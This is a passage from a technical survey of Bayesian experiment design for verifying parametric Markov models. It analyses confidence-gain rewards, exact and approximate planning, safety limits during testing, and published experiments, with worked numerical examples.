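The starting distance is the same for every plan, so the plan with the highest expected total reward also has the highest expected final distance from 0.5. The final distance is 0.5 minus the probability that the best guess is wrong. The optimal plan therefore minimises the expected error probability at the end of the budget, even though the tester receives the reward in parts along the way.

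Suppose the docking vehicle's tester plans four steps: reverse into the misaligned position, retry, reverse, retry. If both retries are safe, $C$ goes from 0.40 to 0.497 and then to 0.571. The rewards are −0.097 and +0.068 for the retries and zero for the reversing moves. The total is −0.029 because the tester started 0.60 sure that the property fails and ends 0.571 sure that it holds. However, the verdict has changed from "fails" to "holds". Both retries are safe with predicted probability $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac12$, so the plan's expected gain is $\tfrac12(2\cdot0.571-1)\approx0.071$. In the same situation, any one observation alone had an exact gain of zero.

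The same cancellation occurs if the tester replaces $|0.5-C|$ with $1-h(C)$, and the plan then maximises the expected information about the answer. Shen and Huan (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, prove a related result for information about the parameters, measured by how far each observation moves the belief (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). These movements add up in expectation, though not along a single run of the experiment. *Variational Sequential Optimal Experimental Design using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the result to information about predictions and about which model is right. Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, show that it still holds when the observations so far determine when the experiment stops.

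Splitting the reward across steps makes planning easier. Wijesuriya and Abate point out that when the reward comes only at the end, a planner has to simulate complete trajectories before it receives any.

The intermediate distances no longer cancel if later rewards are multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma<1$. Lidayan and colleagues use the form $\gamma\phi_{t+1}-\phi_t$, where $\phi$ is any score of the state and belief, and this does cancel under discounting. They add it to an existing reward as a hint that doesn't change which plan is best. A tester could use such a hint to reward moves that bring the vehicle closer to a retry. With a fixed number of steps, $\phi$ must have the same value in every final state, or the hint changes the objective.

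### Expected counts do not telescope

The cancellation requires the confidence at the end of one step to be the same number as the confidence at the start of the next. Wijesuriya and Abate compute $C_{t+1}$ in the reward from expected counts, but their planner updates the belief with the simulated result. If $\hat C_{t+1}$ is the confidence from expected counts, the rewards add up to

$$|0.5-\hat C_T|-|0.5-C_0|+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\bigl(|0.5-\hat C_t|-|0.5-C_t|\bigr).$$

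The last sum does not vanish. For example, with a uniform belief, the feasible set $[0,0.5]$ and two tests, updating with expected counts leaves $C$ at 0.5 after the first test, so the first reward is 0. The actual result moves $C$ to 0.25 or 0.75. Either value is 0.25 away from 0.5, but the first reward omits this distance. The second reward subtracts it as a baseline and comes to 0.024. The planner therefore assigns the two tests a total value of 0.024, although they raise the expected distance by 0.25.

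The planner can fix this by computing $C$ for each possible next state. This takes moderate computation because $C$ depends only on the counts, so the planner can compute it once for each set of counts and store it.

### The Bellman equation and a two-step plan

Let $V_k(s,\alpha,\beta)$ be the highest expected total reward with $k$ steps left, and $V_0=0$. The Bellman equation expresses it through the values with one step fewer:

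$$V_k(s,\alpha,\beta)=\max_a\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a,\alpha,\beta)\,\bigl[r+V_{k-1}(s',\alpha',\beta')\bigr].$$

The primed counts include the new observation. For a calculation by hand, it is simpler to work with the expected final distance $W_k=V_k+|0.5-C|$. Because the rewards telescope,

$$W_0=|0.5-C|,\qquad W_k(s,\alpha,\beta)=\max_a\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a,\alpha,\beta)\,W_{k-1}(s',\alpha',\beta').$$

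Suppose the requirement is that a retry collides with probability at most 1/3. The belief about $\theta_2$ is Beta(1, 2), so $C=0.556$ and the distance from 0.5 is 0.056. The vehicle is approaching, two steps remain, and a reset carries no penalty.

The calculation starts with the last step. If the vehicle is misaligned, a retry moves $C$ to 0.259 (with predicted probability 1/3) or 0.704, as calculated earlier for the same belief and limit. The distances are 0.241 and 0.204, so

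$$W_1(\text{misaligned})=\tfrac13\cdot0.241+\tfrac23\cdot0.204=0.216.$$

Aborting would leave the distance at 0.056. If the vehicle is still approaching with one step left, no action produces data on $\theta_2$, so $W_1(\text{approaching})=0.056$.

With two steps left, reversing leads to the misaligned position for certain and has a value of 0.216. Docking gets there only after a miss:

$$\tfrac14\cdot0.216+\tfrac34\cdot0.056=0.096.$$

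The best plan is to reverse and then retry, which gains 0.160 over the present distance, compared with 0.040 for docking first. The reversing move itself earns no reward, and its value comes from $W_1$.

With expected counts, the same retry has a reward of −0.0075, so a planner using them would abort to avoid it.

### How fast the number of states grows

Each parameter needs two counters, one for each result. With $n$ parameters and at most $T$ observations, the counters are $2n$ whole numbers that add up to at most $T$, and the number of such combinations is

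$$\binom{T+2n}{2n}.$$

| Parameters | Observations | Count vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5,151 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 60 | 635,376 |
| 2 | 100 | about 4.6 million |
| 10 | 100 | about $3\times10^{22}$ |

These are upper limits, because many steps produce no observation of an unknown parameter and some combinations are unreachable. Multiplying them by the number of system states gives the size of the whole model. For the docking vehicle's ten runs of six steps, that is at most about 3.2 million combinations of state and counts, before including the step number. An ordinary computer can solve a model of this size exactly.

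Counts are much more compact than histories. A hundred observations of one parameter can occur in $2^{100}$ orders, but they lead to only 101 beliefs. For a fixed number of parameters, the number of count vectors grows as a power of $T$, but it grows very quickly as parameters are added, so tying parameters helps a great deal. The largest model that Wijesuriya and Abate test has 4,112 states but only two parameters. They describe its Bayes-adaptive version as impossible to search entirely. Planning all ten traces of ten steps together could involve 19 billion combinations, but a single trace involves at most 4.1 million, which looks feasible to compute exactly.

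Removing a parameter that cannot affect the property also shrinks the model. With 100 observations, going from two parameters to one reduces the number of count vectors from 4.6 million to 5,151. If the removed parameter still affects how easily the tester reaches a useful test, fixing its probability at the current mean keeps the model small but makes the plan slightly less accurate.

### A confidence target instead of a fixed budget

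Counting does not work for systems with continuous measurements. Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate (2016), in *Experiment Design for Formal Verification via Stochastic Optimal Control*, put a Gaussian belief into the state instead. They consider systems in which an input $u$ moves an internal state $x$ in a known way, and an unknown $\theta$ determines the output $\theta^{\mathsf T}x$, which the tester measures with noise. The belief about $\theta$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $R$, so the state of the planning problem is $(x,\mu,R)$. With a single parameter and noise variance $\sigma^2$, a measurement at internal state $x$ changes the belief as follows:

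$$\frac1{R'}=\frac1R+\frac{x^2}{\sigma^2},\qquad \mu'\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\;R-R').$$

The new variance depends on the input but not on the measurement, so the tester knows it in advance. The new mean is random. A larger $x$ narrows the belief more and tends to move the mean further.

Haesaert and colleagues also use a different objective from the final distance from 0.5. They want to reach a confidence of at least $1-\delta$ in either verdict as soon as possible. The target set $K$ contains all states $(x,\mu,R)$ with that confidence, and the safe set $A$ contains the states in which the system may operate during the experiment. An experiment succeeds if it reaches $K$ within $N_s$ steps and stays in $A$ until then.

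To favour short experiments, they multiply the value of success by a factor $\gamma<1$ for each step it takes. The Bellman equation becomes

$$W_k(z)=\max_u\ \mathbb E\bigl[\mathbf 1_K(z')+\gamma\,\mathbf 1_{A\setminus K}(z')\,W_{k+1}(z')\bigr],\qquad W_{N_s}=0,$$

where $z$ is the current state, $z'$ the next one, and $k$ now counts the steps already taken. This discounting does not cause the telescoping problem, since the only reward comes at the target. It is equivalent to a chance of $1-\gamma$ that something interrupts the experiment at each step. A small $\gamma$ can favour gambles. With $\gamma=0.6$, certain success at the third step is worth $0.6^3=0.216$, less than a 40% chance of success at the first step and none afterwards, which is worth 0.24.

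Under this target, every final confidence below $1-\delta$ counts equally as failure, including $C=0.95$ when $\delta=0.01$. This suits a tester who needs a particular confidence level for certification and can keep testing. If the tester must instead give a best guess after ten runs, the final distance from 0.5 is a better objective.

The equation rarely has an exact solution, so Haesaert and colleagues use fitted value iteration. Working backwards one step at a time, they replace the expectation with an average over simulated next states and fit a small neural network to the resulting values. The network replaces a table of values, which would quickly become too large. With $n$ internal states and $n$ parameters, $(x,\mu,R)$ has $2n+n(n+1)/2$ dimensions, which is 3 for $n=1$, 7 for $n=2$ and 75 for $n=10$. With 50 grid points in each dimension, a table would need 125,000 entries for $n=1$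 and about 780 billion for $n=2$.

### The trap at the edge of the feasible set

The case study has one parameter, and the property holds if $\theta$ lies in $[-1,1]$. The internal state follows $x(t+1)=\tfrac12x(t)+u(t)$ from $x(0)=0$, and the noise variance is 0.5. The tester can apply an input of −1, 0 or 1 at each step, for at most ten steps. The confidence must reach 0.99, the discount factor is 0.6, and the safe set excludes nothing.

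Haesaert and colleagues compare their method with what they call the standard approach, which chooses all inputs beforehand and predicts the final belief by reducing the variance while leaving the mean unchanged. This fails if the mean starts at the edge of the feasible set. With $\mu=1$ and $R=0.3$, about half the probability lies above 1 and a tiny amount lies below −1, so the confidence that the property fails is 0.5001. Narrowing the belief around 1 moves that tiny amount back inside the feasible set, and the confidence falls towards 0.5. The standard approach therefore selects the least informative experiment. It applies no input, so $x$ stays at 0, the measurements consist only of noise, and the confidence can never reach 0.99.

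The adaptive plan takes into account that the mean will move. After an input of 1, $x=1$, and the measurement reduces the variance from 0.3 to 0.1875. The mean shifts by a random amount with standard deviation 0.34, usually far enough to favour one verdict clearly. Ignoring the distant edge at −1, the expected confidence in the better verdict after this one measurement is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan\sqrt{\tfrac{0.3}{0.5}}\approx0.71.$$

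The optimal first input at the edge is accordingly 1 or −1, never 0.

Repeating the same input makes the second measurement more informative, because $x$ carries over from step to step. A second input of 1 brings $x$ to 1.5, and the measurement there adds 2.25 times the precision of the first, which added $1/R$. A second input of −1 would bring $x$ to −0.5 and add only a quarter as much as the first. If the mean is near 0, the variance has to fall below 0.151 for a confidence of 0.99, and two inputs of 1 reduce it from 0.3 to 0.10.

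The standard approach and the expected-count shortcut both mistakenly narrow the belief around its current mean. Abate co-authored this 2016 warning and the 2017 and 2019 papers that use expected counts.

The case study gives the computed values of different starting beliefs and the inputs that follow from them. It shows that the standard approach can get stuck, but it does not compare the lengths of simulated experiments, so it does not show how many measurements an adaptive plan saves on average.

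### Why a bad plan does not spoil the confidence

Haesaert and colleagues stress that errors in solving the planning problem do not affect the validity of the reported confidence. The neural network influences only which inputs the tester applies, and the rule for choosing inputs cancels out of Bayes' rule, just as it does for the docking vehicle's test actions. With a poor network, the tester collects less useful data, so it takes longer to reach a confidence of 0.99 or runs out of steps first.

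This protection covers only planning errors. If the prior, the noise variance or the form of the model is wrong, the confidence is wrong even if the plan is good. The protection also does not extend to safety, because an inaccurate value function can underestimate the risk of an input, and the system may then leave its safe set during the experiment. The case study could not reveal this problem because its safe set contained every state.

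### Fixed and adaptive designs

Shen and Huan treat greedy choice and batch design as two restrictions of the full planning problem. A batch design fixes all experiments before any of them starts, so later choices cannot depend on earlier results. Full planning searches a larger set of options that includes both, so the optimal plan is never worse than either.

A small example shows what adapting can add. A vehicle has two latches, and the requirement is that each slips with probability at most 0.5. The tester started from uniform priors, has tested each latch once without a slip, and has two tests left. Both beliefs are therefore Beta(1, 2), and $C=0.75^2=0.5625$.

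| Plan | Expected probability of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|
| No further tests | 0.438 |
| Test the same latch twice | 0.349 |
| Test each latch once | 0.326 |
| Test one latch, then choose | 0.321 |

If the first latch holds, the adaptive tester tests the other one next, since a slip there would reverse the verdict. If the first latch slips, $C$ falls to 0.375. A good result from the other latch would raise it only to 0.438, but a good result from the same latch would raise it to 0.516 and reverse the verdict again, so the adaptive tester repeats the first test. The advantage over testing each latch once is small here. Greedy choice would find the same plan, because both latches are available at every step.

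Adapting later experiments to earlier results sometimes has no benefit. Cheng and Huan study a linear model with Gaussian noise, $Y=\theta\xi+\text{noise}$, in which the tester chooses the strength $\xi$ between 0.1 and 3. The variance of the belief depends only on the chosen strengths, so the expected information about $\theta$ does not depend on the results. One, two, three and four experiments at full strength provide 2.203, 2.547, 2.749 and 2.892 nats in total. With a penalty of 0.25 nats per experiment, the best plan is to do exactly two, whatever the first result.

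This changes if the tester wants to know whether a property holds, say $\theta\le0$. After one measurement at full strength, the standard deviation of the belief is 0.33. If the mean is 2, the property almost certainly fails and a second measurement is pointless. If the mean is 0.1, $C$ is 0.38 and a second measurement is useful. The variance is the same in both cases, so a plan based on information about $\theta$ is the same for both.

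Haesaert and colleagues had used an intermediate design in 2015. They chose a complete input signal of 100 steps before each experiment, but averaged over where the posterior mean might end up, which avoids the trap at the edge. They built the signal from five sine waves, which reduced the search from 100 separate inputs to five amplitudes and five phases. The tester updates the belief after each experiment and uses it to design the next signal, but does not respond to measurements during the experiment. This is a reasonable compromise if the equipment requires a prepared input signal or if measurements arrive faster than the planner can compute.

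### Continuous systems with less prior structure

The Gaussian update above requires a model that is linear in its parameters. *Experiment Design with Gaussian Process Regression with Applications to Chance-Constrained Control* (Anderson, Byl and Hespanha, 2025) drops this requirement and describes the unknown dynamics by a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every state and input. The method designs one additional trial so that a controller computed afterwards performs as well as possible. In the paper's simulation, a vehicle has to stop between 1 and 1.05 metres from the start (the units are illustrative) and may overshoot with probability at most 25%. The designed trial led to an acceptable controller more often than a random trial or a fixed run of the currently best inputs.

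Their designed trial is a fixed input sequence. In one comparison, starting from ten earlier trials, it did worse than running the current best controller, which could respond to the state during the trial. Anderson and colleagues report that designing a policy also worked better than designing a fixed sequence in preliminary tests.

Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, keep the Bayes-adaptive MDP but simplify the belief. They train several neural networks to predict the next state and give each a probability, which rises when its predictions fit the data. These probabilities make up the belief, so it is a short list of numbers even if the system's state is continuous. They aim to learn a policy that fulfils a task, such as balancing a pole while avoiding certain zones. On two versions of this problem, their method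 converged after 180 and 160 training episodes, compared with 250 and 220 for a method that learns no model. The comparison does not separate the benefit of planning over beliefs from the benefit of having a model.

A verifier could use the same list to compute $C$ by adding up the probabilities of the networks that satisfy the property. This would be risky with few networks, because the data concentrate the probability on the best-fitting one even if none of them describes the system well. $C$ then approaches 0 or 1 even though that confidence is unjustified.

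Other recent work on continuous systems verifies them from given data and does not address which experiments to run. *DARSY* (2026) computes a policy and a guaranteed lower bound on its success probability from a fixed set of sampled transitions. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) uses Bayesian inference to verify safety when the tester can measure only the system's outputs. To use such methods, a planner would need to predict how each possible experiment would change their guarantees.

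### Safety limits during the experiment

The tests that reveal the most about a danger are often the most likely to cause it. The docking vehicle's tester can learn about $\theta_2$ only by risking collisions. The safe set of Haesaert and colleagues makes this conflict explicit, but its effect depends on how the tester counts accidents.

Suppose a retry is allowed to collide with probability at most 0.1, the prior on $\theta_2$ is uniform, and the tester wants a confidence of 0.95 in either verdict. A verdict of "holds" takes 28 safe retries in a row, since $1-0.9^{29}=0.953$. Under this prior, the probability of such a run is 1/29, so if any collision ends the experiment as a failure, the chance of success is only about 3%.

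The formula in the 2016 paper is more lenient because it requires safety only until the experiment reaches the target. A collision on the first retry lowers $C$ to 0.01, and a collision on the second lowers it to 0.028. Both establish "fails" with more than 95% confidence, so they count as success. Their probabilities are 1/2 and 1/6, which brings the total chance of success to 70%. A tester who cannot tolerate a single collision should therefore remove collided states from the target set as well as from the safe set.

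Hau and Abate add a simpler safeguard. After the planner picks an action, the program uses the learned model to estimate the probability that the action leads directly to an unsafe state. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program takes the planner's second choice instead. Over 40 training episodes, this reduced average violations from 21.5 to 18.7, with a spread of about 2.6 on each figure. After ten episodes there was no reduction. The safeguard misses dangers two steps ahead, and as described it does not check whether the second choice is safer.

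In Anderson and colleagues' simulation, the trial continues even if the vehicle overshoots into the unsafe region, but they call adding constraints to the design critical for real applications. In verification, a strict constraint also limits what the tester can learn. If it rules out every retry, the tester needs a simulator, a padded test vehicle or a slower approach speed to get data on $\theta_2$. A slower approach may change $\theta_2$, in which case the data apply to the real vehicle only if the model relates $\theta_2$ at the two speeds.

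## Approximate plans and what they gain in simulation

Exact planning over beliefs is feasible only for small models with few parameters. Polgreen and colleagues describe two methods that need less computation, and Wijesuriya and Abate describe a third. All three score observations by the expected-count gain, so they share its faults, and each adds its own simplification.

### Scoring every memoryless strategy

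Polgreen and colleagues use this method in their experiments. A program lists every way of assigning one fixed action to each state. For each of these strategies it takes three steps:

1. Replace the unknown probabilities with their current means, which turns the model into an ordinary Markov chain.
2. Follow the distribution over states through the $N$ steps of a trace, multiplying by the transition matrix each time, and add up how often the trace should use each transition.
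3. Add these expected counts to the Beta counts and calculate the expected-count gain.

The tester runs the best-scoring strategy for a batch of traces, updates the counts and repeats the search.

The docking vehicle has only two such strategies. With six-step traces and the beliefs from the first five runs, always retrying gives an expected 1.19 docking attempts and 0.30 retries per trace. Always aborting gives one docking attempt and no retries.

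Fixing the means causes a small error because a miss makes further misses more likely. The correct expected number of retries is 0.32. The expected-count shortcut itself can cause much larger errors.

Restricting an agent to memoryless strategies can also lower its probability of success. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) proves this with a binary tree of depth $d$, in which one of the $2^d$ leaves, chosen uniformly at random, holds a reward. The agent can return to the root from any leaf. An agent with memory rules out each empty leaf and tries another, so with enough time it always finds the reward. A memoryless agent with one fixed choice at each branching visits the same leaf every time and succeeds with probability $1/2^d$, or about 0.1% for $d=10$. If it instead chooses at random, it finds the reward within 1,024 attempts with probability 63% for the same depth.

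Polgreen and colleagues consider only strategies with fixed choices, but they pick a new strategy after each batch of traces. If each batch contained only one trace, the tester would never have to repeat a useless trace.

Computation time depends mainly on the number of choices. If $k$ states offer two actions each, there are $2^k$ strategies, or about a million for $k=20$ and a billion for $k=30$. Polgreen and colleagues ran models with up to 1,000 states and found that scalability depends on the number of actions. Long traces also slow down the second step.

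### Freezing the gains

The other method of Polgreen and colleagues avoids listing strategies. The program calculates the gain $G_{s,a}$ of each state-action pair once, from the current beliefs, and treats it as a fixed reward for the whole trace. It then works backwards from the end of the trace:

$$x_s^t=\max_a\Bigl[G_{s,a}+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,x_{s'}^{t+1}\Bigr],\qquad x_s^N=0.$$

Here $T$ contains the mean transition probabilities. This is ordinary dynamic programming and takes only $N$ passes through the transitions. To get a memoryless strategy, Polgreen and colleagues suggest discounting later rewards instead of fixing the number of steps. With neither a discount nor a fixed number of steps, a strategy could collect unlimited reward by repeating a loop.

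The simplification ignores that running a test changes the value of running it again. Polgreen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has three actions in its initial state and two parameters, which have the same prior and matter equally for the property. A trace starting with $\alpha_1$ contains only one parameterised transition. A trace starting with $\alpha_2$ gives information about both parameters, while one starting with $\alpha_3$ gives information about $\theta_1$ only. With frozen gains, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ get the same score, so the program picks one arbitrarily for the first trace. Scoring the whole trace favours $\alpha_2$.

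The vehicle with two latches gives a numerical example of such a tie. Each latch must slip with probability at most 0.5, both beliefs are Beta(1, 2), and two tests remain.

| Plan | Total of frozen gains | Expected counts for both tests | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the same latch twice | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.089 |
| Test each latch once | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.111 |

Expected counts over the whole plan break the tie correctly, but only by 0.003. That margin is smaller than the sampling error of 10,000 posterior draws, so a program that draws a new sample for each plan could easily choose the wrong plan.

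The two parameters' gains stay equal only until the batch ends, because they are frozen during it. Updating the beliefs after one trace about $\theta_1$ makes the gains differ, so freezing them does least harm when the tester replans often.

A negative gain causes a bigger problem. In the model with an irrelevant parameter, the first observation of the relevant one scores −0.088. With frozen gains, ten such observations total −0.88, so the program avoids these observations for the whole trace, even though scoring their expected counts together would give a positive result.

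### Temporal difference search

Wijesuriya and Abate adapt a search method that others developed for the game of Go. Wijesuriya and Abate presented an early version on a 2018 poster. The method learns a function $Q(s,b,a)$, which estimates the total future gain from taking action $a$ in state $s$ with belief $b$. It learns from simulated traces, called episodes, which start from the tester's current state and belief:

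1. Choose the action with the highest $Q$, or a random action with probability $\varepsilon$.
2. Draw the next state from the predicted probabilities and update the simulated belief.
3. Calculate the reward $r$ and choose the next action $a'$ in the same way.
4. Calculate the temporal difference error,
$$\delta=r+Q(s',b',a')-Q(s,b,a),$$
which is the difference between the new estimate and the old one.
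5. Adjust $Q$ in proportion to $\delta$, for this step and, with decreasing weight, for earlier steps of the episode.

The program therefore learns at every step rather than only at the end of a trace. The basic method can oscillate instead of converging, so a further term corrects the direction of the adjustment.

Wijesuriya and Abate train on 1,000 episodes. At step $t$ of an episode, they set $\varepsilon=1/(t+1)$ and multiply each adjustment to $Q$ by $1/(t+1)^{0.65}$. As printed, both schedules restart with each episode. In a ten-step episode, the multiplier falls from 1 to 0.22, then returns to 1 at the start of the next, so late episodes can still change $Q$ as much as early ones. Convergence proofs normally require the multiplier to shrink towards zero.

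After the search, the tester follows the resulting strategy to the end of the trace. The program then updates the real counts and searches again from the new belief. Wijesuriya and Abate call this essentially open-loop control, because the plan stays fixed while the tester collects data.

### The features and their limits

A table of $Q$ values for every belief would be too large, so Wijesuriya and Abate use the formula

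$$Q(s,b,a)=y(b)^{\mathsf T}\,W\,x(s,a),$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights to learn. The vector $x$ marks the current state-action pair, together with all pairs whose outcomes have the same parameters. What the program learns about docking at one station thus carries over to another station with the same $\theta_1$. The vector $y$ represents the belief by $Z$ numbers. Each starts at $1/Z$, and after every simulated step the program multiplies each of them by the predicted probability of the result.

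The update as printed is flawed because it keeps all $Z$ numbers equal. They start equal, and the program multiplies them all by the same factor. The belief then only scales the values of all actions in a state together, so the action with the highest value is the same for every belief. The strategy is therefore memoryless until the next search, although the method is meant to use memory.

The code may differ from the printed formula. Wijesuriya and Abate reset $y$ when one entry approaches 1 and the others approach 0, which could not happen if all entries were equal. The particle filter they cite as their model would avoid the problem, because it gives each entry its own sampled parameter vector $\theta^{(j)}$ and multiplies the entry by the probability of the result under that vector. Once rescaled to sum to 1, the entries are posterior weights.

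Even with correct weights, a linear formula fits the confidence gain badly. Wijesuriya and Abate justify the formula with a known result that action values in a Bayes-adaptive MDP are convex in the belief. That result applies to rewards that depend on the state and action, but the confidence gain depends on the belief itself.

A uniform belief with the feasible set $[0,0.5]$ is a counterexample. It is an equal mixture of "$\theta$ is below 0.5" and "$\theta$ is above 0.5". Under either one, the verdict is certain and a test has no value. A convex or linear function that is zero for both can't be positive for the mixture, but the exact gain of a test for the mixture is 0.25. Replanning after each batch reduces the problem, since $Q$ then only has to be accurate for beliefs near the current one.

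### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search is another way to plan in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and it needs no features for the belief. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) describes its four phases. The program first follows promising actions through the tree it has built, drawing random outcomes. When it reaches a state with an untried action, it adds that action to the tree. It then simulates the rest of the trace, choosing actions by a simple rule, often at random, and uses the result to update the average value of every action on the path. Under mild assumptions, the choice at the root converges to the optimal action as the number of simulations grows.

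For verification, each outcome would update the Beta counts, and the final distance $|0.5-C|$ would be the simulation's result. Beliefs with different counts have separate nodes in the tree, so the plan can respond to outcomes during a trace. The search is weak where it relies on random moves, because these can miss a useful test. If the test requires five particular moves and each state offers two actions, a random simulation makes those moves on average only once in 32 attempts. No published work appears to test this search with the confidence gain as its objective.

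### What the methods cost

The table compares the work needed to compute one plan for traces of ten steps. The model is a consensus protocol with 4,112 states, 7,692 transitions and two parameters, the largest in either paper. The figures for temporal difference search use the published settings of 1,000 episodes and $Z=50$.

| Method | Confidence calculations | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring every memoryless strategy | one per strategy | up to 77,000 multiplications per strategy |
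| Frozen gains | one per parameter | up to 77,000 multiplications |
| Temporal difference search | up to 10,000 | about 25 million weight updates |

Wijesuriya and Abate report that scoring every strategy ran out of memory on this model and timed out after an hour. The computation needed for temporal difference search depends on the number of episodes, the trace length and $Z$, but hardly on the number of states. However, the vector $x$ has 50 entries for more than 4,000 state-action pairs, so it cannot give each pair its own entry. This compression may matter little for ten-step traces, which stay close to the initial state.

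No experiment includes frozen gains, although they need by far the least computation. A tester with a large model could reasonably try them with the exact gain or the information about the answer instead of the expected-count gain, and replan after every trace.

### The experiments of Polgreen and colleagues

Polgreen and colleagues tested their method on a small simulated model in which the probability of completing a task must be at least 0.5. They compared three ways of collecting data: the best-scoring memoryless strategy, a memoryless strategy picked at random, and random actions at every step. For each true parameter value they calculated the mean squared error of the final confidence,

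$$\text{MSE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(G-C_i)^2,$$

where $G$ is 1 if the simulated system satisfies the property and 0 if it doesn't, and $C_i$ is the confidence after run $i$. A tester who always reports 0.5 has an error of 0.25.

With ten traces of two or ten steps each, the best-scoring strategy was more accurate than both alternatives except near the edge of the feasible set. Confidence also approached 1 faster under this strategy when the true value was 0.7.

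Polgreen and colleagues also tried other divisions of the data. Their slides list seven combinations of trace number and length, four of which total 40 transitions: two traces of 20 steps, four of ten, five of eight and eight of five. Accuracy varied little between them. Trace length probably matters more in models where the parameterised transitions are further from the start.

The slides also show that one action in the test model has outcomes with probabilities $\theta_1$, 0.25 and $0.75-\theta_1$. Since $\theta_1$ therefore cannot exceed 0.75, the feasible set $[0.369,0.75]$ has only one boundary among the possible values, at 0.369. A uniform prior on $[0,1]$ gives a quarter of its probability to impossible values, so $C$ starts at 0.38 instead of the 0.51 that a uniform prior on $[0,0.75]$ would give.

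Polgreen and colleagues set $\theta_2$, which does not affect the property, equal to $\theta_1$ after checking that this did not change the confidence results. If the program also pools the counts, every parameterised transition is equally useful. The experiment then measures how many such transitions a strategy reaches, but not whether it distinguishes relevant parameters from irrelevant ones.

For a single parameter, we can calculate how the error depends on the number of observations. The table uses a uniform prior on $[0,1]$.

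| True value | Correct verdict | No observations | 2 observations | 10 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | fails | 0.145 | 0.133 | 0.090 |
| 0.35 | fails | 0.145 | 0.171 | 0.280 |
| 0.6 | holds | 0.383 | 0.339 | 0.148 |

When the true value is 0.6, ten observations cut the error by more than half, so a strategy that reaches more parameterised transitions has a clear advantage. At 0.35, just outside the feasible set, ten observations nearly double the error. The prior already favours the correct verdict, and a few observations often favour the wrong one when the true value is this close to the edge. A strategy that collects more relevant data can therefore look worse in this range. Averaging the error over true values drawn from the prior would avoid this, because extra data cannot increase that average.

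### Three cases with temporal difference search

Wijesuriya and Abate used the same error measure in three simulated cases. They again set the two parameters equal, and the table gives the values of this shared parameter for which the property holds.

| Case | Property | Holds for | Traces | Methods compared with temporal difference search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 6 states and 12 transitions | complete the task with probability at least 0.5 | 0.369 to 0.75 | 10 of length 10 | best-scoring memoryless strategy, a given randomised memoryless strategy, random actions |
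| Smart building with 4 states | avoid a given state for 20 steps with probability at least 0.35 | 0 to 0.16 | 10 of length 20 | best-scoring memoryless strategy |
| Consensus protocol with 4,112 states | finish with all coins showing one with probability at least 0.25 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 10 of length 10 | a given randomised memoryless strategy, random actions |

Temporal difference search had the lowest error overall in each case, with higher errors near the edges. In the consensus protocol, the true values ranged from 0.25 to 0.75, so the experiment covered the edge at 0.5 but not the one at 0.2. The best-scoring memoryless strategy was not included in this case, so the results show only that planning beats two undirected ways of collecting data on a large model.

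Neither paper gives the number of runs behind its averages or the uncertainty of its error curves. The results point in the same direction across the cases, but they don't support a precise estimate of how many tests planning saves.

### Why memory cannot explain the smart-building result

In the building model, a room is either occupied or empty and its window is either open or closed. The state to avoid is an empty room with an open window. Slides by Wijesuriya and Abate give all the transition probabilities, which are enough to work out the best way to collect data.

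The only choice is whether to switch a fan on or off while the room is occupied. With the fan on, all probabilities are known and the room stays occupied, so the step provides no information. With the fan off, the occupants leave with unknown probability $\theta_1$. Once the room is empty, each step shows whether people return, which happens with probability $\theta_2$.

A tester who always keeps the fan off therefore gets an observation at every step. Switching the fan on only delays the next observation. Always keeping it off is a memoryless strategy, and under the paper's counting rule no strategy with memory can collect more data. This model has only four memoryless strategies, so they are easy to list.

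Wijesuriya and Abate nevertheless found a clear advantage over the best-scoring memoryless strategy. This advantage must come from how the earlier method scores strategies or how the program implements it. The expected-count gain may explain it. Suppose a transition of probability $\theta$ has occurred twice in 17 observations. The belief about $\theta$ is then Beta(3, 16) and $C=0.567$. Adding the expected counts of 19 more observations gives Beta(6, 32) and $C^{\text{pred}}=0.555$, which is closer to 0.5. The 19 observations therefore score −0.013, while keeping the fan on scores 0, so the program would switch the fan on and learn nothing.

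Because the edge is at 0.16, beliefs like this are common when the true value is 0.13 or 0.14, as it is in two of the comparisons for this case. Temporal difference search also uses expected counts in its rewards, so it can make the same mistake. A record of which actions each method chose would settle the question, but Wijesuriya and Abate do not report one.

### Comparison with Bayesian statistical model checking

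Wijesuriya and Abate also used the building to compare their confidence with Bayesian statistical model checking, which checks whole traces against the property and computes a probability distribution over the share that satisfy it. They set the shared parameter to 0.24, which violates the property, and collected ten traces of 5 to 50 steps. Their confidence, which is based on transition counts, gave the correct verdict with much shorter traces than statistical model checking did.

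Ten-step traces illustrate the reason. If the room starts empty with the window closed and the fan stays off, 53% of them have not yet entered the forbidden state. These traces don't determine whether the system would enter it within the full 20 steps, but each still contains ten observations of the parameters. Wijesuriya and Abate expect the difference to be larger for the consensus protocol, where statistical model checking might need traces of 1,000 steps or more.

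They ran statistical model checking on traces from three sources: temporal difference search, the best-scoring memoryless strategy and random actions. The traces from temporal difference search led to the correct verdict fastest, which they interpret as evidence that these traces contain more information. The comparison is confounded, because statistical model checking estimates the probability under the strategy that produced the traces, while the property concerns the worst case. With the fan always on, the room never empties after people arrive, and every trace satisfies the requirement whatever the parameter is. With the fan always off, the probability of avoiding the forbidden state for 20 steps is 0.19, well below the limit of 0.35. Traces can therefore lead to the correct verdict faster just because the fan was off more often.

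Even complete traces with the fan off would leave some doubt, because on average about two in ten would satisfy the requirement, compared with 3.5 in ten for a system exactly at the limit. Using transition counts therefore has an advantage, but it depends on having the correct parametric model, which statistical model checking of complete traces does not need.

### The missing comparison with the optimum

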